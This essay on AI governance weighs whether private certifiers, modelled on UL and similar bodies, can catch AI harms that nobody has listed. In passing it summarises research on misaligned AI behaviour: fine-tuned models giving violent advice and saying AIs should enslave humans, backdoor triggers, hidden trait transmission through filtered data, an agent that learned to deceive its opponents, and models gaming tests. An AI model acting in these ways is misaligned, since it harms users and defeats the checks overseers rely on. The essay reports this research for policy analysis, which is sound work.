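# Private Certification and Verification as a Way to Govern Unanticipated AI Risks

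## Private certification, verification and unanticipated risk

In private certification, a body outside government examines a product, process or company and formally states that it meets a standard. Makers of electrical goods have used private certification for more than a century. In recent years, lawyers, AI researchers and some legislators have proposed it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

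One of their main reasons is that nobody can list in advance every way such a model may do harm. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) traces the difficulty to the gap between what a designer intends and what the system does. (Clark works for Anthropic, itself a frontier developer.) The designers of a car engine know what the spark and the piston are for and can test the engine against that. The designers of a language model sell a tool whose uses they cannot list, and part of its appeal is that it may solve problems they cannot solve themselves, which makes its behavior hard to predict or check. This leaves unanticipated risks, which are harms that the people writing the rules did not list or could not describe precisely enough to write a rule against. Because a certificate always refers to something that somebody has written down, the central difficulty with private certification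 is whether it can help with harms that nobody has written down.

### The vocabulary

Testers and certifiers take their terms from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organizations. Its definitions build on the "specified requirement", a need or expectation that someone has stated. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that something meets such requirements. Verification means checking with evidence whether a claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is the process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the requirements are met, and ISO/IEC add that those requirements must be defined before the audit begins. In accreditation, a higher body judges whether the certifier is competent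 and impartial.

ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about what has already happened is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about future use is plausible. Most of what the public wants to know about an AI model concerns the future, so even a very good examiner will often be certifying plausibility. However, ISO/IEC allow general requirements as well as detailed ones, and much of the hope for certifying against unlisted harms depends on this. A scheme can require a company to search for hazards that the scheme doesn't name, and an inspector can then use professional judgment to decide whether the company has searched properly.

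Checks on a product are classified by who performs them. In a first-party check, a company examines its own product or has a consultant it controls do so. A customer who audits a supplier makes a second-party check. ISO/IEC also puts product-safety regulators in this category, because they stand in for users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Under this definition, the company being checked can still pay for a third-party check.

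Brundage and colleagues want third parties to assess frontier AI because developers are otherwise "checking their own homework". A developer racing to release a model has an incentive to judge it safe enough, and its staff may share the same blind spots. But outsiders who see only public information can miss most of what matters, so the proposed assessors would need deep access to confidential material as well as independence.

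### How a pressure cooker gets its mark

Advocates of AI certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as an example. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the engineer William Henry Merrill started it in Chicago in 1894 with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional organizations of fire insurers. It has since become three bodies: a research institute, a nonprofit that writes standards and a publicly traded company that tests products.

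UL 1026, *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*, sets an unusually clear safety requirement for electric pressure cookers, which must withstand five times their maximum design pressure.

The nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement (2026) publishes the standard. Manufacturers, regulators, academics, consumers and others sit on its committees and vote on the text. Staff run the committees but do not vote, and anyone may propose a change. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standards Council of Canada accredit the organization to develop standards. It calls its committees balanced, but Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found no generally accepted definition of balance and wide variation in how standards bodies apply it.

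Testing is a separate business, in which UL Solutions, a publicly traded company, competes with laboratories such as Intertek, which certifies products to the same standard, UL 1026. When the standard changes, the laboratory has to review its old files. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2022) covered a March 2021 revision on touch controls that took effect in March 2023. Intertek used a similar notice, *SUN*, to tell manufacturers that they would lose their listings unless their products met a revision that took effect in 2017. ANSI's *Standard for Electric Household Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* (2026) records another revision in June 2026, which included changes to the requirements for electric pressure cookers.

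The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, approves, or "recognizes", the testing laboratories. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a laboratory must be able to do the tests, inspect production after certifying a product, handle complaints, and stay completely independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who use the equipment. OSHA audits the laboratories regularly and requires them to renew their recognition every five years, but it does not write the test standards. Its supervision can get problems fixed, but it isn't fast. UL applied in October 2023 to add one test site in Michigan. According to OSHA's *UL LLC* (2026), assessors visited in February 2025 and found some failures to meet the rules, UL dealt with them, and the approval took effect in March 2026.

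Hardly any law requires the cooker's maker to get the mark. *Selling Electrical Products to the U.S. Market* (2020), a presentation from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains that the commission's own rules require outside certification for only one kind of electrical product, electric toys. But many retailers refuse to stock uncertified goods, some states and cities require certification, and OSHA requires it for electrical products used at work, where it can penalize the employer but not the manufacturer. Local inspectors also rely on the certification system because, as UL Standards & Engagement (2025) notes, UL standards are compatible with the national installation codes.

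The part of the CPSC presentation most useful for understanding unanticipated risk describes hazards that safety standards had missed. In 2004, CPSC staff noticed a pattern of hand injuries to small children from paper shredders, including amputated fingers. A standard already limited access to moving parts. Staff bought ten shredders, found where the standard fell short, and worked with UL's committee on a new test, which the committee adopted. Rope lights, which are strings of lamps inside a plastic tube, were in people's homes before any safety standard covered them. UL issued one in July 2002. In both cases, a public agency with injury records found the problem, and a standard then applied the remedy to every manufacturer. This is the agency's own account, so it may give little attention to hazards the laboratories caught. Even so, the method works only after people have been hurt. Brundage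 and colleagues point out that oversight in many industries began only after major disasters, and argue that the greatest risks from AI call for more foresight.

### Four degrees of firm-led assurance

"Firm-led" assurance varies in how much control the examined company keeps. In self-certification, the company keeps nearly all of it, because it does the checking and issues its own declaration. OSHA describes the European CE mark as such a manufacturer's declaration and does not accept it in place of a laboratory's mark. Some rules for frontier AI are close to self-certification. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers define measurable risk tiers before they decide on a release. Each developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable. The code also provides for outside evaluators, so it is not pure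 self-certification.

With an industry body, companies make the decision jointly instead of each making it alone. ISO/IEC expressly allow a trade association to own a certification scheme. Competitors understand each other's technology and have some reason to discipline a reckless member. But they also share an interest in a standard that all of them can meet. It matters which industry is in charge. UL's early backers, for example, were the insurers who paid for fire damage, not the firms that sold the wiring.

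A company can hire an outside certifier to give an independent opinion, and UL Solutions now sells this service for AI products. UL Solutions (2025) announced that the service is based on UL 3115, an "outline of investigation", which is a set of criteria that UL Solutions itself writes for technologies that have no UL standard yet. The service covers products from circuit breakers to customer-service chatbots, according to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, and the first certificates went to Qcells and Omniconn. The examination is more limited than the UL name might suggest. UL Solutions' chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the service consisted entirely of document review, with no physical testing, and that a certificate covers one version and one use at one point in time. He also said that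 UL Solutions does not declare AI safe in any broad sense.

State-licensed certifiers differ in that a government decides who may certify and can revoke that permission. They include the competing private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, from whom developers must buy oversight, and the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in recent US bills and laws. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, in which the nonprofit Fathom argues for IVOs, cites UL as a precedent. UL is a good precedent for independence and supervision but a weaker one for unlisted harms, because an OSHA-recognized laboratory such as UL may certify only to the test standards in its approved scope, whereas an IVO would have to devise the technical criteria itself.

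### Three kinds of unanticipated risk

AI poses some hazards that nobody has thought of. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report one that they had not expected. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to answer harmless questions unrelated to code by asserting that AIs should enslave humans or by giving violent advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to what its users and makers would want, compared with none of the original model's answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. No similar effect appeared when the training examples showed users explicitly asking for insecure code, for instance for teaching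 purposes.

A certifier with a sensible checklist would probably have passed such a model on everything except the code. The obvious safety test is whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the fine-tuned models typically still did. The researchers could even train a model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger word appeared in the prompt.

Other hazards are familiar but appear in a form that nobody foresaw. Developers have long known that bad training data makes bad models, and the natural precaution is to filter it out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case where this failed. The researchers had a misaligned "teacher" model generate sequences of numbers, then discarded every sequence that contained a number with negative associations, such as 666, using an extra list of 34 forbidden numbers. Training on the remaining sequences,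 which looked harmless, could still make another model misaligned. A rule against harmful content in training data would have addressed the right hazard without preventing this case of it, much as the shredder standard had rules about moving parts but failed to protect children's fingers.

Some well-known hazards also have no measurable limit yet. The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, but there is no agreed equivalent of "five times the maximum design pressure" for persuasion. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will sometimes have to set a principle instead of a number, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars. Kitchen safety standards had the same problem. Unattended cooking was a leading cause of fires, but the standards did not address overheating food until research showed that pan temperature gives good warning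 of ignition. That gave the committee something to test, and UL added an ignition test to its cooktop standard in 2015.

A risk that nobody anticipated can become a known risk that still has no usable limit. This has happened with emergent misalignment, the name researchers give to the insecure-code result. A rule-writer could now forbid it, but it is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews work in which the reported rate changes substantially when researchers score identical outputs with a different judge or threshold, and the cause is still in dispute.

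The case for private certification seems strongest for familiar hazards in new forms. An expert with access who applies a general requirement can catch problems that a fixed list would miss, and a private body may revise its criteria quickly, which Slone gives as a main advantage of the outline format. For hazards with no set limit, such as manipulation, certifiers might well invent better measurements, but how much a society should tolerate is a political question, and Hadfield and Clark themselves warn of a "democratic deficit" when industry settles such questions. For hazards that nobody has imagined, a certificate itself is worth little, but outside examiners could still help by looking for problems and using what they learn at one developer when they examine the next. Brundage and colleagues have some evidence that outside examination works, since British and American testing institutes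 identified problems that developers then fixed before release. Because those institutes are government bodies, the evidence supports outside scrutiny more than it supports private certifiers.

The designers of a certification scheme must decide whether the certificate covers a model, a product or the whole company, and whether the standard consists of fixed tests, general outcomes or a duty to search for new hazards. They must also decide how much access the certifier gets to the developer's internal workings and how much it may accept without checking, which Brundage and colleagues grade in assurance levels. They need to settle who chooses and pays the certifier, preferably without giving it a reason to be lenient. Developers need a reason to take part, such as a legal duty, protection from lawsuits or customers who insist on certification. A public body has to decide who may certify and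 check the certifiers' work afterwards. The scheme also needs rules for who must report an unforeseen harm, how quickly the standard changes in response, when certificates lapse and who is responsible for the damage.

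## Deciding whether private certifiers can cover what regulators cannot foresee

The argument for private certifiers has four premises. Written rules lag behind AI. Developers and specialist firms know more about the technology than government agencies do. Certifiers that compete for business will invent better tests. And a private body can change its standard faster than a legislature can change a law. All four are plausible, but together they show only that a private certifier would be quicker and better informed than a regulator, and such a certifier could still fail to foresee a harm.

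### The four premises

Hadfield and Clark use the term "pacing problem" for the lag between technology and rules. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Several laws and bills identified the most advanced models by a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Developers then learned to make models reason much better by adding large-scale training after the main run. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most advanced.

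Governments can sometimes write rules quickly, but that does little for unanticipated risk. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and Hadfield and Clark describe how a government-authorized standards body soon turned them into concrete tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. Western governments could presumably write similar tests, but a set of forbidden questions covers only the harms that somebody thought to ask about.

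The claim about expertise is partly about money and equipment. Ball points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which has outdated computer systems and too little funding even though both parties support its work. The claim is weaker on talent, and Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have hired able experts. Specialists also do not always know what their own systems can do. Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), a law review article on rare and extreme harms from AI, notes that researchers see only the abilities they test for. For instance, an AI agent that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy also unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

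Better tests matter more for this purpose, because a new kind of test can reveal a hazard that nobody has listed. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator of self-driving cars that collects data from the vehicles and uses machine learning to find behavior that makes accidents more likely, without needing to know in advance what that behavior is. They think such tools will come mainly from private companies that have a market for them, because governments are bad at taking the financial risks involved. Ball expects AI to supply many of the new methods, for example by writing tests automatically.

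Legislatures are slow, but it is fairer to compare private certifiers with an agency that already has legal power to update the rules. Such an agency can also be slow. Kolt describes the EU AI Act's procedure for revising its list of high-risk uses as cumbersome.

### Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market

Hadfield and Clark first published their scheme as a preprint in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. The 2026 article, a later version, starts from two faults in existing AI regulation.

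Laws and guidelines call for AI to be fair or robust without specifying what a fair or robust system must do, a problem that has been called the "technical deficit". Standards for ordinary products, such as the pressure test for cookers, are far more exact.

Governments hope that industry standards bodies will fill in the details of AI rules. Hadfield and Clark argue that this creates a "democratic deficit", because people disagree about questions such as how an AI system should trade efficiency against fairness, and private engineers have no mandate to decide for them. They don't object to engineers writing safety standards for steam boilers, as the private Franklin Institute did in 1836, because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode.

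Under the proposed solution, the government sets the outcomes it wants, as numbers or as principles, and private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, choose the methods. The government licenses several private regulators and checks whether each one's methods achieve the outcomes. Every developer in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Developers can switch regulators, and the government can suspend or revoke a license if a regulator's results are poor.

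Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is about the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. To get a license, the company would have to convince an expert group that its testing justifies "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make a model more useful to would-be bioterrorists. The expert group would define "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art", and could revise the definitions as it learned more.

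Under this arrangement, the government has to name the harm, but nobody has to predict how it will come about. If somebody invents a new way to trick models, the red-teaming company must deal with it because the required outcome hasn't changed. This is an advantage over a checklist, but it doesn't extend to harms nobody has named, because the government has set no outcome for them and cannot judge a regulator's performance on them.

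Hadfield and Clark have a partial answer. They argue that public debate concentrates on a few politically prominent risks, and that a market would give the people who work most closely with AI a reason to notice other risks, even when agencies and developers would rather ignore them. But it is unclear who would pay for this. In their model, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because each must already meet the government's targets to keep its license. A regulator that spends money looking for harms outside those targets will have higher costs than one that doesn't, and a developer has no obvious reason to choose it. Competition could therefore discourage the search unless the government rewards it.

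### Ball's voluntary scheme

Ball names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of his main inspirations, but his scheme is voluntary for developers. He wants a process for solving problems rather than a solution to any particular one, and compares this to a constitution, which sets out how to make decisions without saying what they should achieve. He says he intends the scheme for both "known and unknown challenges".

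A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. Each body would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could apply to any of them for a certificate, and that body would audit the developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The commission would review the bodies periodically and could revoke the license of a negligent one, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

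Ball would have certifiers examine the whole company, because developers change their models almost weekly and use some of them only internally. This should help with unforeseen risks, since a new hazard may well appear inside the company before it reaches the public. He also expects private bodies to pass safety information between competing developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

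His case against a single government regulator has more to do with politics than with foresight. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many other professionals, and he fears that a central agency would give them all one place to lobby for restrictions. Several competing private bodies would be harder to capture, though he admits they are an imperfect remedy.

The scheme is narrower than "unknown challenges" suggests. Ball wants it to concentrate on physical injury and loss of property, the same harms covered by its protection from lawsuits. He would have the statute forbid the commission to consider anything else unless legislators also widened that protection. No one in the scheme would be responsible for an unforeseen harm of a different kind, such as harm to elections.

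Ball's own example of a failure, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, also involves a known hazard. A fictional developer releases a model vulnerable to a well-known attack that has an effective but expensive remedy, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The certifier had quietly agreed to overlook some problems. It loses its license, and all its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid a lax certifier. But it would be much harder to call a certifier negligent for missing an attack that nobody had thought of.

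The newsletter also discusses harms that a developer foresees but outsiders do not. Suppose a developer discovers an unlikely but severe danger that no other researcher has found, and the remedy is expensive. Ball argues that the threat of lawsuits gives the developer a reason to keep quiet, so that it can later tell a court that the danger was not reasonably foreseeable. A certifier with good access might find out about the danger. But one reader replied that the threat of lawsuits also forces companies to think creatively about risks that no rule covers, and that full protection from lawsuits would remove this pressure.

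### Hoverboards and car crashes

In late 2015 self-balancing scooters sold as hoverboards began to catch fire, usually because of their lithium-ion batteries. No safety standard covered the whole device. By February 2016 UL was offering to test hoverboards' electrical systems against new criteria, UL 2272. That month the CPSC told manufacturers and importers to meet the new criteria and warned that it would regard boards that didn't as defective. It had received reports of 52 fires in 24 states since the beginning of December. In July ten companies recalled about half a million hoverboards.

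UL responded quickly to the fires but did not foresee them. Lithium-ion batteries had caught fire in laptops years before, but nobody had the job of testing such a battery in this product before shops sold it. UL was quick partly because it issued its criteria as an outline of investigation, without waiting for a committee vote. The full consensus standard came out nine months later, in November 2016. A public agency, not UL, collected the reports of fires and made it risky to ignore UL's criteria.

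The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers that rates cars but does not certify them, came closer to foresight. The government's frontal crash test runs the full width of a car into a barrier, and the institute's older test used 40% of the width. Most new cars did well in both. But when IIHS studied real crashes of cars with good ratings, it found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries involved only a small part of the front, near the corner. An impact there largely misses the structures that absorb the energy of a crash. In August 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with 25% of its width, on the driver's side. Of the first 11 models tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury cars, only three earned a rating of "good" or "acceptable".

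IIHS looked for harm in cars it had rated good, as we would want an AI certifier to do with the systems it approves, but it still learned from people who had already been hurt. Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response to its new test, but some did so mainly on the driver's side, because that was the side IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating there too. A developer that trains its model to pass a certifier's new test might fix the underlying problem just as narrowly.

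Both private bodies learned faster than the government, but neither foresaw the harm. They could learn because accidents were fairly common, each did limited harm, and records were kept. AI incidents are less fully recorded. Kolt noted in 2024 that a database existed for incidents with AI systems in use, but that there was no equivalent for incidents during research and development.

### Whether several certifiers see more than one

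No certifier can think of everything, but supporters can fairly reply that several certifiers with different methods will miss different things. Hadfield and Clark imagine a market with seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represents the population, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether the results are fair. Kolt argues for variety more generally, comparing regulation to investment. He says a government should hold a "portfolio" of strategies that are unlikely to fail together, and he considers regulatory markets a compelling candidate.

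In Hadfield and Clark's example, however, each company normally deals with only one of the seven regulators. If that regulator's method has a blind spot, all its clients share it. Having a variety of regulators makes it less likely that the whole industry fails at once, but it gives less protection to the users of any particular model. Developers of the most capable models could hire a second certifier with a different method, though this would cost more and most would do it only if the law required it.

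A government could also measure how good certifiers are at finding problems that nobody told them to look for. Kolt suggests a way to do this for bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. Officials would hide flaws in some systems and see whether anyone found them. The same test should work on certifiers, and it would let the government compare them on something other than price. But officials would have to think of the flaws before hiding them, so a high score would be better evidence that a certifier is diligent than that it can find risks nobody has foreseen.

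### Harms that allow no second attempt

The hoverboard fires and the corner crashes were each small enough that society could learn from them. If the first accident is a catastrophe, the lesson may come too late to help. Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's example is an attack on the scale of September 11 or greater, in which malicious actors exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation safety and set off a devastating international conflict. No compensation could make up for this. Waiting for evidence also runs into what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive.

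Supporters can answer that certifiers don't have to wait for accidents. Ball wants them to prevent harm, and Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming companies would look for biological dangers before an attack. This is a good answer for catastrophes that somebody has imagined, and for the rest, a certifier can ask for precautions that don't depend on knowing what will go wrong. Kolt mentions one, "structured access", in which a developer limits how people may use, modify and copy a model instead of releasing it in full.

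It is hard to decide how much to spend on such precautions because nobody can calculate their benefit. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations where people cannot put probabilities on the possible outcomes. For such cases, Kolt draws on the maximin principle, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. He takes it from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks it a poor guide to most public policy but useful under this kind of uncertainty. Kolt would have regulators give extra weight to the worst case, but not pursue safety at the expense of everything else, since restrictions can also block useful inventions, including ones that make AI safer. A certifier that depends on developers' fees would find it difficult to insist on expensive precautions if its rivals did not, so the government would probably have to require them.

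### Government approval before release

The main public alternative is approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and then get a regulator's permission to sell it. The usual model is American drug regulation, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, describes its origin. In 1937 a manufacturer sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. The laboratory of the American Medical Association, a private body, was the first to test it for toxicity, but only after doctors had reported deaths. The public regulator, too, got its main power because of this disaster, when Congress required companies the next year to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

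Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission even to train a model above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator would set requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The proposal also recommends estimating the model's abilities at checkpoints during training, to see how predictable its progress is. If its abilities repeatedly differed from the estimates, that would be a warning, even if nobody could say what the danger was. However, one of the scheme's main challenges is writing a list of requirements that is both specific and comprehensive, which is the same difficulty that leads people to propose private certifiers.

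Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary essay by a political scientist who studies drug regulation, explains why the drug model fits AI badly. Drug regulators can usually count the harms they are looking for. They know that a new drug may damage the liver, they know how to detect the damage, and they have decades of data on what it leads to. Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance to show why this matters. The total harm up to time *t* is

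*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*).

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of accidents so far, and each *Y* is the cost of one accident. To use the model, an analyst needs to know roughly how often accidents happen and how their costs vary. Frontier AI has no agreed list of accidents to count, let alone a record of their costs. Past data can also lead analysts to assume that the worst thing that has ever happened is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter, borrowing Taleb's term, calls the "Lucretius problem". With AI, the largest *Y* might keep growing.

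As a remedy, he suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models would write detailed accounts of what could go wrong, much as military planners do in war games, before anyone tried to estimate probabilities. He warns that somebody being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

Most of this counts against private certifiers as well. Carpenter notes that the lack of agreed ways to measure catastrophic risk is equally a problem for self-regulation, decentralized regulation and a central regulator. Certifiers could do speculative pathology at least as well as an agency, and rival certifiers might produce a wider range of scenarios. But an approval regulator can block a release because the evidence of safety is thin, without having to show what the danger is. A government could give the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's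 market the same power. In Ball's scheme, a developer that fails to get a certificate can still release its model, but without the legal protection. For irreversible harms, the power to block a release matters more than whether the examiner is public or private.

Even a regulator that can block a product's release can be slow to learn what happens afterward. Carpenter cites a study of new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

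### Who decides what counts as harm

Critics of private certification also worry that it hands value choices to people whom nobody elected. Hadfield and Clark answer that governments choose the outcomes and private regulators choose only the methods. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, applies this to IVOs. The government would define outcomes for biological risk, disinformation, child safety, self-harm and similar matters, and IVOs would compete for licenses to verify them. This division is clear enough for harms on the government's list, but when a new effect appears, the certifier has to decide whether it is a harm and how much of it to tolerate, without guidance from an elected body.

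Hadfield and Freedman illustrate the problem with the history of the internet. Private bodies coordinated its technical standards very successfully, but they could not address misinformation and other social harms that lay outside their original task.

Ball thinks legislatures should settle disputes over values, and he makes the same complaint about expert agencies that critics make about private certifiers. He is right that a public regulator isn't automatically democratic. But legislatures take time, and the certifier has to do something in the meantime. It could sensibly act provisionally, explain its decision to the government and accept being overruled. UL 2272 developed in roughly this way. Emergency criteria came first, a public agency supported them within weeks, and a committee gave its approval later in the year. But UL 2272 dealt with fire, which is an easy case because everyone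 agrees that house fires should be prevented. People would disagree about whether a subtle new form of political persuasion needed preventing at all.

Hadfield and Clark expect that after a serious accident, legislators will come under pressure to take over from the private regulators and dictate the details themselves. An unforeseen harm is likely to create this pressure, so the private regulators could lose their flexibility when they most need it.

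### When the argument holds

The argument for private certifiers is most convincing where a hazard first causes small, visible accidents. Somebody has to collect accident reports and get them to the certifiers, as the CPSC could do for hoverboards. The certifiers then need either a standard general enough to cover problems it doesn't mention, or criteria they can change within weeks.

Competition helps only if certifiers gain something by finding new hazards. A government could arrange this by planting flaws for certifiers to find, or by crediting certifiers for discoveries they share with rivals. Either way, it would need its own technical experts. Hadfield and Clark accept this, but they hope to make the government's task easier by having it supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. That may not help with frontier AI, which has so few developers.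 Hadfield and Clark also warn that a competitive market of regulators will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

For harms that could be catastrophic the first time they occur, the argument for private certification fails unless somebody has the power to delay a release when the evidence of safety is weak. Whoever has that power must be willing to hold back a very valuable product because of a danger nobody can describe, and a private certifier competing for developers' business is badly placed to do that alone. Kolt's portfolio approach seems right here. Private certifiers would look for problems and update their tests quickly, and a public body would keep the final say over the few models whose failure might be irreversible.

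## Writing a standard for hazards nobody has listed

Whether a certificate can give any assurance about an unlisted hazard depends mostly on the standard behind it. Some standards set fixed technical requirements, like UL's pressure test for cookers. Others set an outcome that the certifier measures, such as how often a model gives dangerous help. A management-based standard requires the company to find and control its own risks but doesn't specify the controls. A standard can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most real schemes mix these approaches. Fixed requirements rely on the people who write the standard to think of the hazards, while a management process or a safety case leaves that largely to the company.

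### Fixed requirements and the cantaloupe audit

A certifier working from fixed requirements checks the product against a list, so two competent certifiers should reach the same answer. Because an unlisted hazard doesn't affect the result, a company can meet every requirement and still sell something dangerous, and the certifier has no grounds to refuse certification.

Something like this happened at Jensen Farms, which grew and packed cantaloupes in Colorado. On July 25, 2011, a private auditor scored its packing plant at 96%, a "superior" rating. The farm began shipping contaminated melons four days later. According to CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012), the first victim fell ill on July 31, and the final toll was 147 people infected with the bacterium listeria, of whom 33 died. (Earlier accounts give 146 and 30.)

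Investigators found faults easily. FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) describes water pooling beside the packing line, a floor drain that nobody could clean properly, and washing equipment that was still visibly dirty after workers had taken it apart and sanitized it. Of 39 samples from the plant, 13 contained listeria that matched strains from patients. The farm had bought the equipment second-hand that July from a business that used it for potatoes. The purchase apparently began as an attempt to improve safety. CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports that Jerry Walzel, the head of the auditing subcontractor, had advised the farm to replace a cooler because its recirculating water could be a problem. He later told congressional staff that he did not remember whether he had given any advice.

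This was the first listeriosis outbreak traced to a whole fruit or vegetable. Listeria was a familiar hazard in deli meat and soft cheese, so this was a known hazard in a form that nobody had foreseen. Preventing the outbreak did not require foreseeing it, however. The FDA had published draft guidance on melons in 2009, and its officials told congressional investigators that the guidance covered everything they found wrong at the plant. Walzel explained that "guidelines are opinions" whereas "regulations are law", so the audit took off points only for breaking regulations, and there were none specific to cantaloupe processing.

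The auditor did record that the hand-washing stations had no hot water and that the farm put no chlorine or other antimicrobial in its wash water, an omission the FDA later considered a probable cause of the contamination. But the certificate showed only the score. In a letter urging the FDA to reform such audits, Democrats on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2012) wrote that the farm's distributor looked mainly at scores and did not ask growers to fix the faults in a passing audit unless a buyer requested it. They also criticized the visit itself, which one man completed in four hours after the farm had received at least two weeks' notice. A longer visit might have found more problems, but it would not have changed the score much, because the checklist gave no weight to the guidance.

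Checklists are still useful, because fixed requirements are a good way to make every company apply a lesson that somebody has already learned. *Challenges and opportunities for risk‐ and systems‐based control of Listeria monocytogenes transmission* reports that findings from the outbreak later informed both federal sanitation rules for packing plants and the industry's own guidance.

### Measured outcomes

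After the outbreak, retailers told auditors to start taking samples inside the plants they visited. A sample can reveal listeria whether it came from a drain, a truck or a potato washer, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the source. But a sample tested only for listeria would not reveal salmonella, so somebody still has to name the harm, though not its cause, as with the outcomes in Hadfield and Clark's scheme.

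The measurement also has to be informative about cases that nobody tested. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that this is where AI differs from cars and drugs. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometers per hour, it should also protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration. No comparable theory connects a language model's answers on a test to its answers elsewhere. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a mixture of safe and dangerous requests, where all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing whenever it hears "help", and would then answer a request for bomb-making instructions that didn't use the word.

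They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. This slightly overstates the contrast with cars. For cars, the theory covers speed but not every angle of impact, as the insurers' institute discovered when it studied corner crashes. And statistics can support a limited prediction about a system nobody understands, provided future cases resemble the tested ones.

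Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build a certificate on that kind of prediction. (Perl is also one of Stanovsky's co-authors.) A public authority first fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. The certifier then feeds the system random variations on inputs from that range and estimates how often it fails. To limit the error in the estimate, they use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. In its simplest form, if *p* is the true failure rate and *q* is the rate in *n* independent random samples, then

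P(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nt*²).

With about 18,500 samples, a certifier can be 95% confident that the measured failure rate is within one percentage point of the true rate. The certifier doesn't need access to the model's internals or a theory of why it fails.

However, the guarantee covers only the chosen range of inputs, from which Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, and only what the certifier counts as a failure. A certifier could have measured precisely how often Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models refused harmful requests and still have missed the violent advice those models gave.

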